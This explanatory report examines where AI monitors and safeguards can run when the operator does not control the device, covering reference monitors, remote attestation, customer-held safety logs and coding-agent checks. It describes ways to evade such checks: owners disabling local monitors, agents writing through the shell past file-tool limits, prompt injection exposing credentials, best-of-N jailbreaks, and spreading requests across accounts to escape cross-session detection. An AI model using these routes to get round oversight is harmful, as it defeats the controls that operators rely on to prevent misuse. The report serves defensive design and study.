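# Where safety-critical AI and its monitoring can run when the operator does not control the device

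## Who controls the machine, and what a safety check needs

Many AI systems run partly or wholly on machines that their providers do not control, such as customers' servers, developers' laptops, phones and cars. The provider is still responsible for what the system does, so it wants checks like filters for dangerous requests or limits on which files the software may touch. If these checks run on the customer's machine, the customer can usually alter them or switch them off, and if they run on the provider's servers, they catch only what the customer's machine sends. Designers of military computers, payment cards and online games faced the same problem long before language models existed.

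An agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools over many steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a developer's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The agent program on the developer's laptop first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current directory, and finally the developer's request. It sends the prompt to OpenAI's server, where the model runs. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. The output is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program runs the command on the laptop, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back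 to the server. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message for the developer.

OpenAI is the operator here, the party that provides the AI system and answers for its safety. The laptop is the endpoint, the device at the user's end. The device owner is whoever has physical and administrative control of the laptop. This may be the developer or the developer's employer.

This division of labour is not fixed. The address of the model server is a line in a configuration file on the laptop, and as InfoQ (2026) points out, the same program works with open models that the user hosts locally. OpenAI's servers then receive nothing. Even in the ordinary arrangement, the laptop supplies most of the prompt. The program on the laptop sets the instructions and the tool list, while OpenAI's server controls the wording of the top-priority system message.

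A monitor is a person or program that watches inputs, outputs or actions and can block them or raise an alert. One could run on OpenAI's server and read each prompt as it arrives, or on the laptop, where the commands run. Codex confines its own shell commands to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers fall outside it and must enforce their own limits.

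Anthropic, a rival developer, offers agents whose parts can run in different places. Its *Data usage* page covers its coding agent, Claude Code, both on a laptop and in the cloud. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how the company split a hosted agent into a loop that calls the model, a sandbox where code runs, and a log of the session. *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a later option for customers to move the sandbox onto their own infrastructure.

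| | Claude Code on a laptop | Claude Code on the web | Managed agent, customer's sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic or a cloud provider | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Agent program | Laptop | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Tools and files | Laptop | Anthropic | Customer |
| Checks on actions | Permission rules on the laptop; website blocklist at Anthropic | Anthropic's proxy for all outgoing traffic | Customer's network rules and security tools |
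| Log | Plain text on the laptop; a copy at Anthropic unless the customer has zero data retention | Anthropic | Session log at Anthropic; audit log at the customer |

Zero data retention is a provider's commitment not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request. A good log lets somebody reconstruct a whole run. For example, the session log in Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* holds every model call, tool call and result. A plain-text transcript on a laptop is a weaker record because the laptop's owner can edit it.

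### Anderson's three requirements

The usual standard for a check that has to withstand an adversary comes from a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly protected computers by keeping outsiders away from them, and that does nothing against a user who has every right to log in and run programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a "reference monitor", which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

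1. It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, then those programs are part of the security machinery, and they must meet the same requirements.
2. It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can change the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and that nothing gets around it.

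Anderson tried these on a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which looks like a reference monitor. But whenever a program needed input or output it called the operating system's supervisor, which ran with the memory check suspended, so the first requirement failed. One could reply that the operating system was itself the monitor. Then the third failed, because GCOS III ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. As for tampering, several teams had already broken in. Anderson was also sceptical of break-in tests as evidence of safety, since a team that finds nothing leaves the security of the system unknown. (No known team had yet come away with nothing.)

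Today's agents fail in similar ways. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), one of two papers from that year that hold them to Anderson's standard, describes coding agents that check file paths in one tool but not in the next, so a write that the file tool refuses succeeds through the shell. *Kairos* (2026) makes the more general point that a monitor at the layer where an agent requests tools sees only the actions the agent declares. If a declared command starts a script, the monitor may miss what the script does. *Kairos* therefore puts the monitor on the host, across every channel into and out of the agent's isolated environment.

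The third requirement is a problem for any monitor that is itself a model, such as a safety classifier, which scores a request, output or action for a defined kind of harm. Nobody can test a large neural network completely. The monitor's input also includes the text of the action it is judging, as *Ring-0 by Default* observes, so whoever writes that text can influence the verdict. Such monitors can still be useful, but they can't provide the kind of assurance Anderson had in mind.

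### What control of the device undoes

Anderson's scheme assumes that the system identifies its users, that guards and locks protect the hardware, and that communications are secure. The Air Force could arrange all of this in its own computer rooms, but an operator whose monitor runs on somebody else's laptop can't.

Administrative control alone can defeat the first two requirements. An administrator can stop the monitor's process, change its settings, replace it with an altered copy, or install a driver underneath it that feeds it false information. The administrator can also leave the monitor alone and run a different agent program that never calls it. An owner with physical control can also start the machine from another disk, replace a camera's signal with a fake one, or unplug the network cable.

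Security researchers call these man-at-the-end attacks, and the defences against them have a poor reputation. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) describes software protection as a field dominated by "fuzzy concepts and security-through-obscurity". Some designers leave the problem out. *SafeGuard* (2026), a system for detecting threats on endpoints, excludes from its threat model any physically present attacker who has compromised the operating system or firmware, because they could bypass the monitoring program entirely. That exclusion is reasonable for a tool that guards a company's computers against outsiders, but it would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to restrain the person using the computer.

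### Protecting the owner and restraining the owner

The check therefore depends on whether the device owner wants it to work. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an internet engineering document on how one machine can establish trust in another, describes two uses of the same technology. In the first, a phone checks its user's fingerprint and a website relies on the result. The user benefits because an impostor can't log in. In the second, a manufacturer ships an AI model inside a device and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, who may include the customer who bought the device. That customer benefits from breaking the protection.

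Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pressed this distinction when computer makers proposed to build such technology into home PCs. His *Trusted Computing* (2003) accepted that the hardware would improve security but objected that it would also let third parties enforce policies on people's computers against their wishes. The news site LWN quoted the central complaint, that the design made no distinction between programs that protect owners and those "that protect a computer against its owner". Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed letting the owner, and nobody else, make the machine give a false report about its own software. Owners could still find out whether someone had altered their computers, but outsiders could no longer use the reports to dictate what owners ran. The companies behind the standard resisted the proposal.

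Schoen's override also helps test whether a check protects a device's owner or restrains the owner on behalf of others. The test supposes that the owner has a secret switch to turn the check off. If using the switch would harm only the owner's safety, the check is protection. If it would defeat the check's purpose, the check is restraint. A company's rules for its employees' laptops count as protection, since the company owns the laptops and wants the rules to hold. Client-side scanning, which checks content on a user's phone before encryption or after decryption, is restraint when its purpose is to catch the phone's owner.

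The owner is an ally against malware, thieves and misbehaving agents. Malware may gain an administrator's powers, but the owner can prepare for that. For example, Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer in protected hardware that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh proof of the machine's health. This defeats malware that blocks restarts and holds a device for ransom. A thief has physical access to the machine but usually lacks the owner's passcode.

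Agents pose a risk because they work with permissions the user gave them. In an early version of Anthropic's managed agents, code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials for outside services. An attacker could expose those credentials by planting instructions in a document that got the model to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. Some are held in a vault, and a separate proxy fetches them to make calls for the agent. This fix works only if someone trustworthy controls the layer outside the sandbox. An agent that runs with full administrator rights on a laptop has the same power over a local monitor as the laptop's owner.

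### Sealed hardware and remote attestation

To restrain an owner, the operator needs a part of the machine that the owner can't alter. The usual candidate is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the core of the operating system can't read a TEE's memory, the debugging features that would let someone watch or change the program are off, and the hardware can sign a statement of which code it has loaded. Software alone couldn't provide these protections, because an administrator can always load other software that disables it. In the threat model, the attacker controls everything outside the TEE.

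A distant party checks the signed statement by remote attestation. Suppose a company wants to run its model on a customer's server without letting the customer copy it. Combining the accounts of Birkholz and colleagues and of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the exchange goes like this:

1. The company's verification service sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number for this one occasion. The reply must contain it, so the customer can't play back an old reply from before a change to the software.
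2. The hardware measures the program as it loads, by computing a hash: a short fingerprint that, for practical purposes, changes whenever the program does. Where software starts in layers, each layer measures the next before starting it.
3. Inside the TEE, the program generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement, the nonce and the public key. Its signing key is one that the owner must not be able to extract, and a certificate from the manufacturer or cloud provider vouches for it.
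4. The service checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the value for the approved program. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, anyone can compute that value independently.
5. A key server encrypts the model's decryption key with the public key from step 3 and sends it over. Only the program inside the TEE can open it and unlock the model.

The customer can still change the software, but the measurement will then differ and the operator won't release the key. Attestation therefore lets the operator detect a change and withhold something in response. How strongly this discourages changes depends on how much the customer wants what is withheld. This assumes that nobody uses a physical attack on the hardware to extract the signing key or read the memory.

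The same method can show a user that a particular answer passed through a particular filter. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who offers an agent to the public and claims to run a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs, answers or tool calls. They put the guardrail in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and had it run the developer's private agent. For an input *x* and a response *r*, the hardware signs the guardrail program's measurement *m* together with *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The user computes both values independently and compares them with the signed ones. In simulated attacks, the check caught all 10 attempts to alter the guardrail's code, all 100 attempts to alter the signed document, and all 100 attempts to alter the response.

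Screening and generating answers took 25 to 38 percent longer with the TEE. Producing the proof added about a tenth of a second. The price of the machine rose more, from $0.0104 an hour for a small ordinary one to $0.192, mainly because the TEE has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory.

Attestation also reduces the device owner's privacy, because it reveals a good deal about the machine, including whether it runs outdated firmware that an attacker could exploit. The draft *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026) warns that the checking party may be malicious and use attestation to extract sensitive data.

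### What a valid attestation leaves unproved

A valid attestation doesn't show that the inputs are real. The hash *d* commits the program to whatever data it received, which the owner usually controls. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI that runs on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat this as a distinctive weakness of such systems, because users ordinarily control how the phone acquires data before inference. For example, an app that looks for skin cancer can attest that it analysed a certain image, but not that there was a patient in front of the lens. Encrypting the connection doesn't solve this. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) assumes that a hostile owner may control the operating system and drivers, and can therefore change data on its way to the protected hardware even when the channel is secure against eavesdroppers.

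Attestation also does not show that the program works well. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a TEE "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given". Jin and colleagues report that their content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 54 percent of the unsafe material in a test set, and that about four in ten of its alarms were false. Attestation would still produce a valid proof that the filter ran, even when its result was wrong. The guardrail's code also has to be public so that users can verify it, which lets a dishonest developer test material against it until something gets through. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that if the scoring criteria for grant proposals are flawed, attestation proves only that the system applied them consistently.

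One response is to attest behaviour as well as code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system to do this on shared computing clusters. It attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. This would catch an approved program doing something unapproved, but only if the limits are set correctly.

The hardest gap to close seems to be that an unchecked model can run next to the checked one. Attestation evidence describes one target environment, not the rest of the machine. A laptop can prove that a monitored agent is running while its owner uses an unmonitored open model in another window. The proof doesn't establish Anderson's first requirement, because it shows that the monitor is present but not that the owner can't bypass it. Withholding a key helps only if the owner can't get the same capability elsewhere, for example by downloading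 a comparable model for free.

### Failing closed and failing open

A check that depends on a distant server will eventually fail to get an answer. A system fails closed if it then refuses the action, and fails open if it allows the action.

Claude Code has a small example of a check that fails closed but can be turned off. Before the agent fetches a web page, the program on the laptop sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which compares it with a blocklist. If the network blocks Anthropic's server, the fetch fails, even when the customer gets the model from another cloud provider. The documentation also gives a setting that disables the check, after which the agent will try any address without consulting the list. This arrangement is sensible for a check that protects the owner, but when a check fails closed, people whose work has stopped tend to look for a way to turn it off.

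Failing closed also makes all endpoints depend on the operator's servers, so an outage there, or an attack that floods the servers with traffic, stops legitimate work on all of them. Failing open avoids these problems, but it lets anyone who controls the connection disable the check, including malware that can block network traffic. If the check is meant to restrain the device owner, this is close to having no check, because the owner can unplug the cable.

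One compromise is to reuse recent results. Claude Code keeps each hostname result for five minutes, and attestation systems can accept a result until it expires. A longer expiry lets a device work offline for longer, but it also gives a dishonest owner more time to run altered software under an old approval. A service can also reduce access instead of refusing it entirely. *Kairos* lets the agent continue but holds back the effects of its actions until the monitor approves them, which works better for file edits than for actions that must take effect immediately. In a moving car, waiting for a server may be as dangerous as ignoring it, so the check must be able to finish on the car itself, on hardware that the owner controls.

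## Monitoring hosted models when the customer keeps the records

Every request to a hosted model goes to the operator's servers, so a check that runs there can examine all of them. This puts the operator in a much stronger position than if the monitor ran on somebody else's laptop. The 2026 dispute was over what the operator may keep after answering. Many companies had zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, under which a safety classifier can assess a request as it arrives but can't compare it with requests from the week before. Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that this was not enough for their most capable models. By autumn, both offered customers roughly the same arrangement, in which the customer stores the records and automated safety software can read them.

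### From the June rule to the November beta

Anthropic moved first, requiring 30 days' retention of all prompts and outputs when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The rule covered every platform that sold access to the model. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it also applies to the restricted version, Mythos 5, and to later models of similar ability. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but the rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). They could use Fable 5 only in workspaces, which are subdivisions of an account, where they had switched retention on, though they could keep ZDR in the others. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a request to Fable 5 from an account without the required retention setting returns an error.

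Anthropic tried to make the rule easier to accept by limiting access to the records. Automated systems would read them, and staff could open a conversation only by a controlled route, for example after those systems had flagged it. Only a small group of approved reviewers had this access, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each use. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic still predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and might damage its business if competitors didn't follow. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers protested on social media.

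The objections from regulated companies were more specific. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, and it lists their concerns in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A company that lets a new vendor hold its data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audit. Some of the data is also of a kind that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. The company's own staff have the training and clearance for that, and Anthropic's reviewers don't. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) put it, customers had no quarrel with review as such, only with who the reviewer was. (It also pointed out that these 100 were large buyers who had chosen to take part, so they may not represent the market.)

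OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI designed it to look for patterns across related requests without showing any of their content to its staff, and presented it as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored records into cloud storage that the customer controls.

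EFS wasn't ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with ZDR in the meantime. *Covered Models* limits this arrangement to a customer's own internal business applications, with an exception for certain products built on Claude, and Anthropic may withdraw it. The classifiers that check requests as they arrive stayed on. In August, Anthropic had called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests, yet some customers could now go without it for much of the autumn. Either Anthropic thought the risk from vetted businesses was tolerable for a few months, or it thought losing those customers would be worse.

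The public beta of EFS opened on 23 November. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), customers can use it on Anthropic's own platform, the version of that platform on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. The 30-day rule still applies, including to the newest model, Fable 5.2, but the customer can now keep the records.

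OpenAI had promised to start rolling out Private Safety Processing (PSP) in September and to publish a white paper then. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical detail was not yet public. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed "ZDR with PSP" (zero data retention with PSP) among the options for approved customers and referred them to the white paper and a setup guide.

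### The path of a request

Suppose an engineer at a bank that uses EFS asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in a payment program. The request goes to a server that Anthropic or a cloud company runs. Real-time classifiers check the request and can block it. If they don't block it, the model answers. The system then writes the prompt and the response to the bank's own storage, encrypted under the bank's keys, and deletes the temporary copy.

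Monitoring software later reads the stored records. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that it does this in occasional 15-minute scans. Who operates the software depends on where the bank bought access. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment.

If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that this contains the category of harm, the case's status and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no text from them. The bank's security team picks up the case, reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

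A request to OpenAI under PSP goes through similar steps. OpenAI's existing classifiers check the request on its own, and the new system then analyzes it together with related requests. The content is stored either on infrastructure the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

| | 30-day rule, bought directly from Anthropic | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
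|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic | Anthropic or cloud provider | OpenAI |
| Real-time classifiers | Anthropic | Anthropic or cloud provider | OpenAI |
| Stored records | Anthropic | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's infrastructure |
| Encryption keys | Anthropic; eligible customers can add their own | Customer | Customer |
| Alerts | Anthropic | Safety Case to customer; alert without content to Anthropic | Full alert to customer; category and severity to OpenAI |
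| Human review | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |

The two companies handle alerts differently. OpenAI said from the start that it would receive the category and severity of each alert and use them to decide whether to act against an account. The customer gets the full alert and can appeal by sharing the relevant content. Anthropic's September announcement described the flags as going directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there". In November, Turow said that Anthropic would also get an alert, but without access to the conversations. OpenAI makes its own enforcement decision first, while Anthropic relies more on the customer's report.

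OpenAI makes an exception for suspected child sexual abuse images, even for customers with ZDR or PSP. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them and keeps any image that the classifier flags as a possible match so that a person can look at it. Anthropic's terms have a broader exception for any data that the law requires it to keep.

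### Why single requests are not enough

Axios quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A student or system administrator might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

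Anthropic gives other cases. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A classifier that checks only the variation that worked will miss the attack, but the hundreds of failures before it are hard to overlook. Another is theft of a company's login credentials. Each of the thief's requests may look ordinary, and only a change from the company's usual traffic reveals the theft. A third is an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic described in September, in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Any one of those agents might have been given only a small, innocent-looking part of the job.

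An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, shows how weak evidence can add up. Suppose the odds that somebody is misusing a given account are 1 to 100,000 before anyone looks at its requests. Suppose also that each request is of a kind 1.5 times likelier to come from a misuser than from an honest user. By Bayes' rule, each request multiplies the odds by 1.5:

odds after *n* requests = (1 / 100,000) × 1.5ⁿ

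One request raises the odds of misuse to 1.5 in 100,000, which nobody would act on. Ten requests raise them to about 1 in 1,700. After twenty, the probability of misuse is about 3 percent. Thirty requests multiply the original odds by about 192,000, raising them to 1.9 to 1, or a probability of about 66 percent.

The jump is so large because the calculation treats the requests as independent, with each one adding entirely new evidence. But real requests are clustered. A security tester who asks one question about breaking into a server will probably ask twenty more that afternoon, and the twentieth adds very little evidence beyond the first. If the thirty requests cover only five topics, and the requests within each topic repeat the same evidence, the multiplier is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the odds are about 1 in 13,000. A monitor that assumed independence would wrongly flag an honest tester.

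Dependence can also make requests more suspicious together than the product of their separate ratios would suggest. Houze's two questions are an example, because one supplies what the other lacks. This matters for the privacy dispute because if requests were independent, the provider could keep a single running number for each account and delete all the text. Since they aren't, it needs the text, or a detailed description of it, so that the software can check how the requests fit together. Keeping the text also lets the provider search old traffic when it learns of a new method of attack.

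An attacker can try to stop the evidence from accumulating by spreading requests across accounts or over time. If thirty requests come from thirty accounts that nobody connects, each is a separate case at 1.5 in 100,000. If the software looks back 30 days and the attacker sends one telling request every other day, the software never has more than about fifteen to analyse at once, which under the same generous assumption gives a probability of 0.4 percent. Anthropic says that EFS analyses a rolling window of traffic, but its September announcement didn't give the window's length. Help Net Security also noted that the company argued for keeping data for a "meaningful" time without showing that 30 days was the right number.

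Even at 66 percent, about a third of the accounts with such a record belong to innocent people. So a person has to review the conversations before a bank is cut off, and under both new systems the reviewer works for that bank.

### What a customer could do to the records

An administrator at the bank can delete files from the bank's storage, stop the monitoring software from reading them, or withdraw the encryption key, which makes the whole store unreadable at once. This falls short of Anderson's standard, which requires the mechanism to be tamper-proof.

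Hosting the model strengthens the provider's position, because the provider handles every request before any record exists. Under EFS, the records go from the provider's side to the customer's storage, so the customer can't choose which conversations to hand over. The customer can refuse to receive the records or withdraw the key, but the provider would easily notice either one, because the write or the next scan would fail.

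Deletion of a few records is harder to spot. As a simple defence, the provider could keep a timestamped hash of every record it writes. At the next scan, the software could compare these hashes with the store and find any record that someone had removed or changed. The provider would learn nothing useful about the conversations from the hashes. The two launch announcements don't describe such a check or what either company does when records go missing.

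Anthropic does make selective deletion of the stored material, which it calls Sealed Safety Data, difficult in another way. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation for EFS, reports that the records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses, in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. An administrator who wants to remove one incriminating conversation therefore can't find it by searching the text, but might still identify it by the time of the record, or could delete a whole afternoon's records.

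The customer's security team is supposed to review the flagged transcripts, but the sealed format leaves it unclear how, because the Safety Case holds only the transcripts' numbers. The team may have to look up the conversations in the company's own application logs. If so, the quality of the review depends on how good those logs are and whether the person under suspicion can edit them.

Once the provider notices a gap in the records, it can respond effectively by no longer serving the model. Anthropic already refuses requests to Fable 5 from accounts with the wrong retention setting, and it could treat missing records the same way. But records can also go missing innocently, through an outage at the cloud provider or a mistake in somebody's access rules, so the provider has to decide whether to stop service when records are missing (fail closed) or continue it (fail open). A grace period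 of a few hours might be a reasonable compromise, though a fast automated attack could finish within it.

### How software reads what staff cannot

Both companies promise that their staff can't read the content, but both use software that reads it. The customer's keys encrypt the stored records, so the software needs the customer's permission to decrypt them and look for patterns. In ordinary cloud storage, the key stays inside a key-management service, and the customer gives a particular program permission to use it. The service logs each use, and the customer can cancel the permission. EFS customers control their access policies and audit logs, which is consistent with this arrangement.

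So the provider still has some access to the records. According to Help Net Security, only automated monitoring systems have access on the provider's side, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review the content. The customer needs to know what enforces that restriction. If it's only a company rule, an engineer with enough privileges could presumably break it. When the cloud company runs the software, the customer has to trust the cloud company's engineers instead of Anthropic's.

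In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that auditors can check them. Tetali also names difficulties with such designs, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because detection software has to change whenever attackers change their methods, and a company that can update the software could also change what the software reports. For example, a monitor that sends out only a category and a severity today might send excerpts after the next update, unless somebody outside the company can inspect the new version before it runs.

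The keys also don't protect a request while the model is processing it, because the model has to read the prompt. OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide the prompt from the company even during processing. Without it, customer custody mainly protects the accumulated history. An intruder who got into Anthropic's storage, or an employee who abused their access, would not find a month of the bank's conversations there.

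### When the customer is the suspect

In most of the cases Anthropic describes, the customer wants the monitoring to work. A bank would want to know if its credentials were stolen or if its agent had started breaking into internal databases. By the secret-switch test in the previous section, these cases count as protection. The bank's security team may review alerts better than the provider's reviewers, because it knows which engineers test security as part of their job and which work in the mortgage department.

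A rogue employee is manageable if they neither run the storage account nor read the alert queue. If they do either, the alert warns the person it's about. It's worse still if the customer itself is dishonest, such as a front company that a criminal group set up to get access, because every Safety Case then goes to the criminals. They can learn from it which of their methods the software recognises, and report it as a false alarm.

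The alerts that the providers themselves receive are the main defence against this. They don't depend on the customer's honesty, and a provider can suspend an account that keeps producing severe ones. But a category and a severity level are weak evidence. A firm that tests its clients' security will produce the same alerts as a gang that breaks into companies, and the provider can't tell them apart without seeing some content. In an August interview about OpenAI's system for CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that building such a system was perfectly feasible and that the hard part was verification. On Gogia's account, Anthropic at that time wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the records of the case and the provider to keep the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's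 position.

It also helps that both companies restrict these arrangements to customers they have vetted, since a well-known bank is unlikely to be a criminal front. Vetting is less informative when the customer builds its own product on the model and resells access to thousands of people. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for their users' conduct, but a reseller's security team then has to police strangers who bring the company revenue.

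Both companies keep some power to return to holding the records themselves. Under its general terms, Anthropic may, "regardless of arrangement", keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems have flagged them. The terms make no exception for EFS, although Anthropic has told EFS customers that it keeps no copies once the records reach their storage. The clause may cover only flags from the real-time classifiers, which run before the records go to that storage, but a bank's lawyers would want written confirmation.

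OpenAI's version is more explicit. Its documentation describes a ladder of arrangements:

- By default, OpenAI keeps logs for monitoring abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days.
- Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves customers' content out of those logs but lets them use features that store data for other purposes.
- ZDR does the same and also switches off the optional storage of responses.
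- ZDR with PSP adds automated monitoring of records in storage that the customer controls.
- Private Retention with PSP, formerly called Eyes Off, keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. No person reviews it unless the law requires that.
- Safety Retention lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and lets its staff read it.

OpenAI can move a customer to either of the last two by declaring particular models ineligible for the customer's existing arrangement. To impose Safety Retention, it must consider the move reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. This power is the closest either system comes to dealing with a dishonest customer. If a customer's explanation for an alert is unconvincing, OpenAI can start reading what the classifiers flag. However, OpenAI promises written notice in advance, so a guilty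 customer can behave well from then on, or leave. The customer also keeps the earlier conversations, which are the ones an investigator would want.

Private Retention has a different weakness, which is that OpenAI may keep flagged content but only a sample of the other requests. Cross-session detection is meant to find requests that no classifier flagged, and a sample leaves out most of them. In the illustrative calculation, a sample of one in ten would keep about three of the thirty requests, and the odds of misuse would come to 3.4 in 100,000. Sampling may work better against attackers who send thousands of requests. OpenAI doesn't give the sample size in its documentation.

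### Who should hold the records

The privacy argument for customer custody is strong where the customer already has legal duties to the people in the records, as a hospital or law firm does. A model provider's good intentions don't remove those duties. Each extra copy of the records increases the risk of theft, and review by the provider exposes clients' secrets to more people. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that Anthropic consulted, described the appeal of keeping the records itself: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

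Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage, for reading and writing records, and for key operations. Turow expects these fees to be "immaterial". The staff who work through the alerts will probably cost more. Customers using EFS also can't submit new jobs to Anthropic's batch processing service or run its hosted agents. Other features remain available but store data outside EFS, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on EFS to block them. If a developer at the bank uploads a file through one of these features, Anthropic will store it, perhaps without the developer noticing.

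One safety argument for having the provider hold the records is that the investigator doesn't work for the organisation under investigation, and the suspect can't delete the evidence. Another is that a provider with everyone's records can compare an odd request at one company with a similar one at another. This matters because, as Anthropic argued in its case for retention, sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts. The comparison is much harder if each company's records sit in a separate store under separate keys, and the alerts that reach the provider contain too little to replace it. An attacker with stolen credentials from ten companies could divide the misuse among them, so that each company's records contained only a tenth of the evidence.

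Detection is also easier to improve when the provider keeps the records. Anthropic can't train the classifiers on EFS data, so when the software misses a new kind of attack on a bank, Anthropic learns from it only if the bank discovers the attack and chooses to report it. False alarms are also hard to learn from, because a busy security team may close a doubtful case without reading it, and Anthropic can't distinguish that from a careful review that found nothing. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS before the beta, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave detection rates or false-alarm rates when it announced its system.

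Letting the customer keep the records seems to give up fairly little when the customer is a vetted company with a competent security team, as long as the provider writes the records itself, notices when they disappear and gets its own alert. If the provider has reason to distrust the customer, the arrangement gives up most of the benefit of retention, and the provider would do better to refuse it than to hope that the alerts suffice. Customers can also turn down the provider's terms, and Anthropic had worried in August about competitors that didn't follow its rule. A bank that can't accept the rule can use an older Claude model with ordinary ZDR or go to another company, and Anthropic's cross-session monitoring then covers none of its traffic.

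## AI agents that act on the user's own computer

The provider of a coding agent can apply every check in the previous section to the conversation with the model, but commands that delete a folder or upload a file run on the user's laptop. Claude Code and Codex therefore have a second set of checks there. These can protect the user from the agent's mistakes, but they do very little to restrain a user who wants the agent to do harm.

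### What the provider can see and block

| Step | What reaches the provider | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer makes a request | The request, plus the instructions and tool list that the laptop adds | Provider, by refusing to answer |
| The agent reads a file | Whatever part of the file goes into the next prompt | Laptop |
| The model asks for a command | The full text of the command | Provider, by withholding it; laptop, by not running it |
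| The command runs | Nothing during the run; afterwards, the output that the laptop sends back | Laptop |
| The developer runs a command in another window | Nothing | Laptop |

The provider is in the best position to intervene when the model generates a command, because the provider's own server produces the text. A classifier on that server can stop the reply before it reaches the user's computer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes blocking safeguards and monitoring among its measures for released models.

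The provider may learn very little from the text of a command. Suppose the model asks to run a script called build.py, which came with the project. If the script copies a folder of customer records to a stranger's website and prints "build finished", the provider receives only that message.

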